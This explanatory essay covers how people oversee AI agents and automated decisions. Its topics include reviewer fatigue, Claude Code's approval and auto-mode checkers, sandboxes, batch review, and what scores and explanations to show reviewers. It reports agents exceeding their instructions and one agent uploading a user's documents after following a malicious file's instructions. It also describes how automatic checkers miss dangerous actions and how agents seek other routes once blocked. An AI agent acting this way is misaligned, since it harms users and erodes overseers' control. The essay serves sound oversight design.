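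False alarms and misses damage trust in different ways. Human-factors researchers distinguish compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means getting on with other work while it is silent. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) studied 32 students who monitored a system with an automated aid while doing a tracking task. An aid prone to misses seemed to affect only reliance, while one prone to false alarms affected both and hurt overall performance more.

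A reviewer who has dismissed 99 false flags may therefore be slow to act on the next one and may waste time rechecking actions that the detector passed. This doesn't mean false alarms are always the worse error, because the students' task involved nothing like the harm of leaking a customer database.

### What approval rates show about agents

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, works on the user's own computer. For a long time, it asked for approval by default before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%, which the company thinks suggests that many users are approving requests by reflex.

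A high approval rate alone doesn't prove inattention, because the right rate depends on how many requests are bad. If 7% are bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 93%, but so would someone who refused 7% of requests at random.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. So users do reject proposals when they have something to disagree with. But a user can reject a plan because she prefers another approach, so the difference doesn't measure how well people spot danger.

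Planting bad requests is a more direct test of attention. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, and swapped one permission request in each session for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

This is strong evidence that reviewers can miss dangerous commands even when the reviewers are not tired. It is less clear how well the numbers apply to ordinary use, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose from a destructive command. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and used the result to support replacing manual approval with an automatic checker.

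People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic argues that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed.

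That explanation is plausible, but interruptions aren't necessarily safety checks. The most common reason Anthropic identified for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Users who approve every action also have less need to interrupt, because they can redirect the agent when it asks.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code changes in public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general.

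Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, partly because people commented less as they approved more. But better code would also give reviewers less to comment on, and the agents received updates during the period. The study had no direct measure of code quality. Repeated approval may also come from pressure to keep work moving rather than from growing trust, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions.

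### A model of a reviewer who tires

If reviewers get worse as they check more cases, there should be a point beyond which sending more cases makes a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this. An automatic guard gives each action a risk score, approves those below a threshold, and sends the rest to a reviewer. The reviewer's reliability after ℓ reviews is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

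where C is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to C reviews. Each further review then lowers the chance by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, the chance is 60% at the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied the formula to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deleting a folder. A dangerous action gets through if either the guard or the tired reviewer approves it. When more actions are sent to the reviewer, the guard misses fewer dangerous ones, but the reviewer misses more.

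| Reviewer capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan says that fatigue is an assumption in this model. No people took part, and the best share to send is below 100% because Turan assumed that reliability falls with load. The percentages also depend on the set of actions. Turan had labelled 83 of the 125 actions, or 66%, as needing approval or blocking, so a best share of around two-thirds is unsurprising. If only 1% of an agent's actions were harmful, the best share could be far lower.

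The model also assumes that fresh reviewers catch everything, but Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in their sessions. The later drop to 5% fits declining reliability, but testers who reached 50 requests may have differed from those who didn't, and each tester saw only one dangerous command.

Turan also had a language model label the actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The three agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the actions safe, and the cautious one 45. Simulated reviewers are a weak substitute for real ones, but people may well disagree in the same way. An organisation would then have to decide whose attitude to risk to base the threshold on.

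*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) compares several policies for when an agent should ask for approval, again using an assumed rate of fatigue. The policies ranked differently depending on that rate. Asking less often helped only if the agent still asked about the cases that mattered.

### Sorting by harm and reversibility

One way to choose those requests is to review only irreversible actions that could do serious damage. In a sample of nearly a million actions by its customers' agents, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the example agent would take eight such actions a day, and a reviewer could spend three minutes on each and finish in under half an hour. Anthropic used Claude to make these estimates, often without information on what happened to the action afterwards.

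Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most approval requests with automatic checks, sorts actions in a similar way. Reading and searching files need no check. Edits inside the project folder also need none, because users can review them through version control, which keeps earlier versions. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to an automatic checker.

This kind of sorting can fail because some actions that look harmless aren't. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. They propose asking the user before an agent reads sensitive files. Reading a file doesn't change it, but if the agent finds a password there and passes it on, the leak can't be undone. Auto mode allows the reading and relies on later checks to stop the agent from sending secrets out.

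Sorting actions one at a time can also miss harm that builds up over several steps, as in the invoice case, where copying rows into a file looked routine. A reversible action can be undone only if somebody notices the damage while the old version still exists. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing in the request whether the user could recover from the action, and asking for extra confirmation if not. A designer can also route cases by the AI's confidence, as in a fact-checking study discussed later with explanations.

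### Reviewing changes in batches

A system can hold back reversible changes and show them all at the end, instead of asking about each one. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that does this. The agent works on what looks like the real files, but its edits, deletions and renamings take effect only when the user accepts them. The user sees the net result, such as a deleted log or an altered settings file, and doesn't have to predict what a command will do. The system still asks immediately when the agent tries to read sensitive files.

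Agents using this system noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In the other three, the changes remained on hold, so the user could still reject them, though a tired user might miss them in a long list.

Batching also means that the reviewer may find a mistake only after the agent has built on it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents, using an AI model to trace each error. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median delay before an error became visible was 67% of the run. Restoring the agents' own state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. A reviewer who checks only at the end also can't take back messages the agent has already sent.

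### Standing rules

Users can also decide in advance which kinds of action to allow. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group had to decide on every action, and another only on those an AI model referred to them. The third first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

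The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the group that set rules blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for the group that approved everything individually. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1).

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that approved everything individually. Part of that difference may come from selection, because people who chose "never" for a type of request didn't see those requests. Selection can't explain why the rule-setting group had less protection overall, since the 40% blocked in that group includes everything the "never" rules stopped.

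This result suggests that people don't automatically take more care over a shorter list. But the session lasted only about 11 minutes, so it is weak evidence about fatigue over a working day. Some of the unrequested actions were also mild, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of the people who approved everything individually allowed.

An "allow" rule lets every action it covers skip review, including ones the user never imagined. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules nearly as broad because they let the agent run any program in a language such as Python.

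### Sandboxes

A sandbox is an environment that limits which files and network connections an agent can reach. This rules out many dangerous actions, so the agent needs to ask for permission less often. Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission requests by 84%, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*.

The agent can still do harm inside the boundary without the reviewer receiving a request. For example, it can delete the project it is working on. It can also do harm through a permitted connection. In one case that Anthropic describes, an agent followed instructions in a malicious file and uploaded a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox allowed the upload because the agent needed to contact Anthropic's servers to work. Anthropic fixed this by blocking requests that didn't carry the user's own session credentials.

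Isolation can hide activity from other safeguards too. Security teams found that their monitoring software couldn't see inside the virtual machine that contains Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but that isn't live monitoring. If a sandbox is too strict, legitimate commands fail and the software asks to rerun them outside it. Zhong and colleagues found that these repeated requests push users to turn the sandbox off.

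### Automatic checkers

Auto mode's checker has two stages. A fast filter errs towards blocking, and a slower stage then reasons about whatever the filter flagged. The filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second stage cut false flags to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

In the example of 1,000 actions, the filter alone would produce about 84 false flags and catch 9.3 of the 10 harmful actions. Both stages together would produce about four false flags and catch 8.3. About two-thirds of the flags would then be real, which would save reviewers a great deal of attention and reduce their tendency to miss rare harmful actions. But the estimate of missed actions is uncertain because Anthropic had only 52 real examples of an agent overstepping its instructions.

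In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the planted commands, far more than the testers did. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, the company also found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

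The checker sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the results of those actions or the agent's commentary. This makes it harder for an attacker or the agent to talk the checker into approving something. But if an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the checker has no evidence of whether the agent looked the name up or invented it. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up" some work doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the work's history.

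When the checker blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task. Claude Code asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The user therefore sees few of the blocked actions and none of the dangerous actions that the checker allowed by mistake.

Checking a random sample of unflagged actions would reveal some of those misses, but slowly. The original detector leaves 892 actions unflagged each day, one of them harmful. A reviewer who checked 20 of the 892 each day would come across a harmful one about every 45 days.

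## Choosing which numbers to show and supplying the facts behind them

Adding a number to a review screen can make good cases look suspicious. If the screen turns numbers red whenever they look unusual, some good cases will get red marks, and each added number will produce more of them.

Suppose the screen scores every agent action on 20 independent measures, and each measure turns red on 5% of harmless actions. The chance that a harmless action gets at least one red mark is

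1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64%.

In the running example of 1,000 actions a day, about 635 of the 990 harmless actions would have a red mark.

Now suppose only one of the 20 measures is useful. It turns red on 90% of harmful actions, while each of the other 19 turns red on 5% of all actions, harmful or not. If the screen showed only the useful measure, it would mark nine harmful actions and about 50 harmless ones, so about 15% of the marked actions would be harmful. If it showed all 20, only 1.5% would be harmful.

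The designer could make every threshold stricter instead of removing measures. To bring the share of harmless actions with any red mark back down to 5%, each measure would have to turn red on only about 0.26% of them. Under the normal-curve assumption used in the earlier threshold table, the useful measure would then catch about 55% of harmful actions instead of 90%. Removing the 19 useless measures would reduce the share of harmful actions caught by very little in comparison.

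### Correlated measures, composite scores and averages

Real measures are seldom independent. A large payment might turn three measures red at once: its amount, its size compared with the customer's usual payments, and its share of the account balance. Correlation means fewer good cases get a red mark, because the false marks fall on the same cases, but it also makes a single fact look like several pieces of evidence.

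Suppose each measure turns red on 50% of bad cases and 5% of good ones, so a red mark multiplies the odds that a case is bad by ten. If 1% of cases are bad, one red mark raises the chance that a case is bad to about 9%, and three red marks from independent measures raise it to about 91%. If the three measures are copies of one another, the chance is still about 9%, and a reviewer who treats the marks as independent will be far too suspicious.

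Composite scores reduce clutter by combining measures into one number, but they can hide the measure that matters. Suppose a payment has five risk scores out of 100, and the screen shows their average. A payment that scores 40 on all five measures averages 40, but so does one that scores 25 on four and 100 on the fifth, which checks whether the payee's name matches the account. The reviewer needs to check the name on the second payment but can't tell that from the average. Naming the highest-scoring measure beside the average would help.

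Averages over many cases have the same problem. An AI that is right on 98% of 900 routine claims and 68% of 100 unusual ones has an overall accuracy of 95%. That figure doesn't help an officer reviewing an unusual claim. Two systems with almost the same average accuracy can also need different amounts of human review. Wang and colleagues cite an evaluation called READY, in which two systems differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. One needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6% to reach the same reliability target of 76%.

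### An experiment with clear and opaque models

A designer might instead add numbers that show how the model works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,800 paid online workers. The model was a simple price formula, far from a modern AI system, but the experiments remain some of the most careful on this question.

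Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments, the same eight facts about each one and the same predicted prices. Some people saw a clear model, with its formula on the screen, while others saw a black box that gave only the prediction. The model used either two of the facts or all eight. The two-fact formula was

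price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

This formula has no term for bedrooms, so it overprices small apartments with many bathrooms. To test whether people would notice, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives a price of about $1.5 million, of which $700,000 comes from the second and third bathrooms.

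In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve more. People shown a transparent model that used two facts were best at guessing what the model would predict. On ordinary apartments, though, they followed its predictions no more closely than people shown a black-box model that used eight facts. On average, participants would have done better by copying the model's predictions.

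On the three-bathroom apartment, people with a clear model stayed closer to the inflated price than people with a black box. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with a clear model made larger pricing errors than people with a black box, but they didn't stay significantly closer to the model's prediction. People with no model did better on this apartment than those who had one.

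The second experiment divided the prices by ten, in case New York prices had confused people, and had similar results. The clear eight-fact model, which put the most numbers on the screen, produced the largest errors on ordinary apartments. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the clear model no longer made people worse at correcting its mistakes.

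In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a message that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people with the clear model again did worse on the unusual apartments. When the message was shown, both groups moved further from the inflated prices, and the difference between them was no longer significant.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. The fourth experiment is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, because a message that points out the problem should help people whatever made them miss it. Perhaps seeing the arithmetic made the price look justified.

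The researchers themselves used the formula to work out which apartments the model would get wrong. A designer could therefore leave a model's workings off the screen where someone judges a single case, and give them to the people who audit the model.

Later tests are inconclusive. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) compared clear and black-box models for predicting bike demand. People's average error was slightly lower with the clear model (108.75 vs. 115.90), but the difference was not statistically significant. Average error also doesn't show whether people became better or worse at noticing large mistakes. *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations* (2024) tested explanations of how an AI turns questions into database queries. Some participants who received the most detailed version complained that it was long and complicated.

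### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Removing numbers doesn't help a reviewer who lacks the facts behind the ones that remain. In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities adopted a model that scored childcare benefit applications by their risk of being incorrect. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), which draws on an investigation by the Dutch Data Protection Authority, the model gave an application points for each of several dozen risk factors and added them up. The authorities approved low-risk applications automatically and sent those with the highest scores to an official, who could label them fraudulent. The official received no information about why a score was high.

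Lacking Dutch citizenship was one of the risk factors and raised an applicant's score. An official who saw only that an application was high-risk couldn't tell whether the rating came from contradictory dates on the form or partly from the applicant's nationality.

The authorities suspended benefits for the parents the system selected and demanded more evidence, often without saying what was missing. They falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later analysed applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely to be selected for checks, NL Times reports.

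The bare score was only one cause of this harm, and Amnesty International doesn't attribute all of it to the model. Under the strict rules of the time, parents might have to repay large sums because of a missing signature. The authorities also had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of the operation, which gave them a reason to pursue weak cases. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that a parliamentary inquiry also criticised politicians and the press for creating hype.

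Officials also selected people by nationality themselves. After a fraud alert concerning 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Officials who worked this way might not have objected if the screen had listed nationality among the reasons for a score.

The case shows that officials lacked a fact they needed to recognise a discriminatory score. It can't show how many would have acted on that fact, because there was no comparison group of officials who saw the reasons.

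### Child-welfare workers who had other information

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff at a child-welfare hotline also received a score without reasons, but they often made good decisions when the score was wrong. The staff decide whether a call about possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. From August 2016, a tool gave most calls a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool predicted a high enough risk that a child would be removed from home, the screen marked an investigation as mandatory, but a worker could decline it with a supervisor's approval.

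A fault then caused the tool to miscalculate some scores, partly because database searches wrongly returned zeros. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and what the workers did. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction.

Workers used the tool. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after its launch, but their choices matched the scores more closely afterward. Among calls whose correct score made an investigation mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

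The hotline workers also seemed to notice many of the errors. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the others. Of the families investigated, social workers opened a case for more than half of those with too-low scores and for 15% of the rest. This suggests that the hotline workers were responding to real signs of need.

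Workers were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all calls marked as mandatory, and 57% of those that the fault had wrongly marked. There was no clear sign that they corrected overestimates among scores below the highest group.

Neither the Dutch officials nor the Allegheny workers received an explanation of the score, so an explanation can't account for the better result in Allegheny. One likely reason is that the Allegheny workers had evidence from hearing the call and could open the family's records, which contained the correct information even when the tool had counted zero. The approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues did vary the facts on the screen, and more facts led to fewer unsafe approvals.

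But De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't isolate the effect of this access, because every worker had it. The workers had also learned to make these decisions without a score, and newer staff might do worse. Most of the errors were small. Some apparent corrections could also have come from workers giving the score little weight, since the calls and records already pointed to the high-risk families.

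De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that displaying the tool's inputs might have helped workers spot the false zeros, or might have led them to trust the summary and stop opening the records.

A similar case in Poland also involved problems besides the display. From 2014 to 2019, advisers at job centres could override an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three categories of support. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) reports that the results were presented in a way that made it hard for advisers to judge whether a result suited the jobseeker. But the advisers also had too much work and too little training, and some managers discouraged or banned overrides.

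Developers may omit useful reasons because they don't know what the user needs. In *Beyond Accuracy, SHAP, and Anchors*, Abba Omar, Nahar and colleagues (2025) asked 124 graduate students to design explanations for a tool that screens for diabetic eye disease. The students could mostly use the technical software, but they failed to adapt the results to the nurses, doctors and patients they had named as users. More detailed instructions led some students to add information, but generally didn't improve its quality. The researchers themselves judged the explanations. The students had no training in the disease, so professional teams that work with clinicians might do better.

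### When a confidence figure helps

Many screens show how confident the AI is in its result, which the EDPS recommends to help people judge whether an output is reliable. The figure only helps if the reviewer knows what it means. Allegheny's scores from 1 to 20, for example, were ranks, so a score of 20 meant that a child was in the top 5% for predicted risk, not that harm was certain.

A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches how often the AI is right. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, give the example of a model that predicts rain with 90% probability on days when it actually rains only 70% of the time. To check for this, a designer can group past cases by the confidence displayed and count how many the AI got right. Here is an invented example with 1,000 cases:

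| Displayed confidence | Cases | AI was right | Actual accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 200 | 130 | 65% |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% |
| 90% | 500 | 400 | 80% |

The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of cases in each group. Here it is

0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 9 percentage points.

The designer could correct this by displaying 65%, 70% and 80% instead.

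But calibration alone doesn't make a figure useful. This AI is right on 74% of cases overall, so a screen that displayed 74% every time would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help the reviewer decide which cases to check. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that confidence scores help people decide better when they reliably track whether the AI is right in each case. In the database-query study, the AI's confidence was above 95% in most examples, including ones it got wrong, so the scores didn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. One participant was struck that the system was 99.99% certain of a wrong answer.

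Whether a reviewer should act differently at 70% and 80% depends on the costs. If q is the probability that the AI is right and the check itself is never wrong, the earlier inequality for when review is worthwhile reduces to

(1 − q) × L > c,

where L is the loss from accepting a wrong result and c is the cost of checking.

Suppose a wrong result takes an hour to correct. If a check takes 15 minutes, the reviewer should check results at 70% confidence and accept those at 80%. If it takes five minutes, she should check both, and if it takes 30 minutes, she should accept both. The difference between 70% and 80% therefore matters only for some tasks. When the times for checking and correcting are known and the same for every case, the system can do this calculation itself and send her only the cases worth checking. The percentage is more useful when she has information the system lacks, for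 example that this customer would lose their home if the result were wrong.

A designer also needs a lot of data to know that the two levels differ. The designer would need about 300 cases with known outcomes at each level to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 70% and 80% accuracy at the usual 5% significance level.

Experimental results are mixed on whether people use these figures well. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites medical research in which AI advice with confidence scores led to more accurate diagnoses than advice without them. Nizri and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which confidence scores helped people trust the AI to the right degree, but weren't enough to improve the decisions that people and the AI made together. For that, the person also needed knowledge that could make up for the AI's mistakes.

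In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who received no explanation rated their confidence in their own decisions at 5.88 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.68 when it was low. They may have barely noticed the difference in the AI's certainty, though a confidence rating doesn't show how they would act.

Nizri and colleagues tested calibration with 325 online workers, who decided whether to cancel an outdoor activity or approve a loan. Calibrating the model didn't noticeably change the correlation between its predictions and people's decisions. This is a weak test, because correlation barely changes if people become more cautious by a similar amount on every case.

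The researchers then adjusted the displayed figures for the way people perceive probabilities. By their formula, people treat a stated 70% as about 60% and a stated 80% as about 68%. Decisions tracked the adjusted figures more closely, but this doesn't mean the decisions were better. A reviewer who kept records would also find that the displayed percentages didn't match the actual outcomes.

People can learn to correct for a misleading figure if they get quick feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge whether an AI was right, based only on its confidence rounded to the nearest 10%. After each of 50 trials, they learned whether it had been. With an overconfident AI, participants' accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. The best strategy was to reject the AI's answers at 70% confidence and accept them at 80%, so participants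 apparently learned to treat those two figures differently.

But the ten-point gap between the displayed figures stood for a much larger difference in accuracy. Given how Li and Steyvers generated the scores, the AI was right about a quarter of the time when it displayed 70% and about 95% of the time when it displayed 80%. Reviewers at work rarely get such a clear signal or such fast feedback. Some participants also saw an AI that was more often right when its confidence was low, and 44% of them failed to learn this.

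### A test for each item on the screen

For each item on the screen, a designer can ask whether a different value would change the reviewer's decision and whether the reviewer can check the value. Suppose a bank's AI has held a payment to a builder, and an employee must release or refuse it using a screen that shows 12 items.

| Item | Would a different value change the decision? | Can the employee check it? | Where to put it |
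| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payee and amount: £8,400 | Yes | Yes, with the customer | Main screen |
| Payee's account opened yesterday | Yes | Yes, in the account record | Main screen |
| Payee's name doesn't match the account | Yes | Yes, in the account record | Main screen |
| No earlier payments to this payee | Yes | Yes, in the payment history | Main screen |
| Invoice for building work | Yes | Yes, by opening it and calling the builder | Main screen |
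| Six times the customer's average payment | Sometimes | Yes, in the payment history | On request |
| Amount in the top 2% for all customers | Rarely, once the amount is known | Yes, in the bank's statistics | On request |
| Fraud score: 82 | Yes | Only through its components | On request, with components |
| AI confidence: 97% | No, it is above 95% on nearly every payment | No | Remove |
| Average fraud score today | No | Yes, in the day's records | Team dashboard |
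| Model version | No | Yes, in the system log | Maintenance dashboard |
| Processing time | No | Yes, in the system log | Maintenance dashboard |

This leaves five items on the main screen, and the employee can open three more with a click. The fraud score has already served its main purpose by sending the payment to her, and the facts about the account give her something to investigate. Any reasons the AI writes itself would need separate testing, because *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate.

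An item can pass both questions and still not help. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between having the right information available, detecting it, and interpreting it correctly. The employee may overlook the account's opening date in a long form, and if the screen shows only the date, she also has to work out that the account was opened yesterday.

Removing items from the screen after judging each one separately can hide important combinations. An apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms is strange, although neither number is unusual alone. A payment at 3 a.m. or a login from a new phone may mean little alone, but together they could suggest theft. A designer who moves both off the main screen needs a rule that brings them back when they occur together, like the message about unusual apartments.

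A short screen can also hide faults in the data. "No earlier payments" might mean that the customer has never paid this builder, or that the database search failed, as happened in Allegheny. The screen should distinguish a true zero from a missing value and let the employee open the original records.

The first question needs care when the AI uses a fact that it shouldn't. Citizenship should not have changed a Dutch official's decision, so a designer who applied the test mechanically would have removed it from the screen, even though it changed the score. Somebody has to see the facts that influence the AI as well as those that should influence the reviewer, and an auditor who looks at many cases may be better placed than the reviewer to do this.

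Finally, reviewers may never open the details. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested hiding a model's workings until the user asks for them, but did not test this. An employee who sees nothing odd on the main screen has little reason to click. New kinds of fraud are a particular risk, because the designer chose the main items based on past frauds. The bank can record which details employees open and compare this with the payments that later prove fraudulent. If employees often left unopened a detail that pointed to the fraud, that detail belongs on the main screen.

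## Deciding whether to show the AI's own explanation

A language model can write a paragraph supporting almost any score or recommendation, so adding an explanation to the screen takes the designer very little work. Explanations often come mixed with evidence. For example, an AI that checks expense claims might write, "The hotel bill is dated two days after the trip ended, which suggests a personal stay." The bill is evidence and the suggestion of a personal stay is explanation, and a designer can show either one without the other.

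Researchers have seldom checked whether explanations help the people who read them. A team at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory found that only 126 of 18,254 papers on explainable AI backed their claims with tests on people, according to Bug.hr's *Samo 0,7 % objašnjive AI testirano na ljudima*.

### What a reviewer can do with an explanation

An explanation is most useful when the reviewer has information that the AI lacks. *Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes such a case in an experiment by the economist Alex Chan. An AI labelled a loan "high risk", possibly because the applicant had a two-year gap in employment. Participants then learned that the applicant had spent those two years on a full-time professional certificate, which is no reason to expect trouble. Reviewers can tell that the certificate matters only if they know that the gap caused the label.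 They can then see that the AI relied on a faulty premise.

Explanations also help people appeal decisions. In 2023 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reminded lenders that they must give borrowers specific and accurate reasons when they refuse credit with an AI's help, according to Infobae's *Los empleados no están cuestionando lo suficiente los consejos de la IA* (2026). An applicant who learns that the bank refused her over an unpaid debt can send proof that she paid it. The employee handling her appeal also needs to know the reason, to judge whether the proof should change the result. Experiments on reviewers' accuracy don't measure this benefit, so an organisation may have to keep an explanation for the applicant even if it doesn't help the first reviewer.

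Some experts judge more accurately when they see the AI's explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% balanced accuracy with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas they caught and the share of harmless cases they cleared. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

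A reviewer who notices that the AI used a bad reason may still correct it wrongly. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment by De-Arteaga and her colleagues in which an AI predicted from short biographies whether people were teachers or professors. Participants overrode it 4.5 percentage points more often when the explanation highlighted words like "he" and "she" instead of words like "research" and "schools". Those overrides were no more accurate than the others. Even if the AI relied on "she" to classify a woman as a teacher, she may still be a teacher, and her biography alone doesn't let the reviewer measure the AI's bias.

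### Evidence without the AI's verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, separated evidence from explanation more carefully than most studies. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, used 1,918 sentences from Gemini models' answers that careful human raters had marked as accurate or inaccurate. They built an AI fact-checker that split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict.

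The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Online workers who checked the sentences by themselves were right on 75.1%, and a majority vote among several workers was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right on only 60.5% and the majority vote on 71.3%. Using the workers' votes for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The improvement was small because people decided only 15% of the sentences.

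Next, Jain and colleagues tested what to show people on the uncertain sentences. They compared ten groups averaging 72 people. One group worked unaided, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's work. For eight of the groups, the table gives individual accuracy on the 280 sentences where they reported it, and otherwise the direction of the effect.

| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
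| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Verdict only | Better than unaided | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better than unaided | Worse than unaided |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Worse than unaided |
| All of these and confidence | 84% | Worse than unaided |
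| Two opposing arguments, each with its own verdict | No clear change | No clear change |

Across all 280 sentences, only search results with quotations clearly improved accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped people much more when the AI was right, with a gain of about 15 points on roughly 60% of the sentences. That alone would have added about nine points overall, but mistakes on the other sentences cancelled most of it.

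This is partly because the routing sent people the sentences on which the AI was least sure, so about four in ten of the verdicts they saw were wrong. People can stop at a verdict with reasons because it is a complete answer, but after reading quotations they still have to decide whether the sentence is supported. Jain and colleagues also point out that the quotations may be sound even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them.

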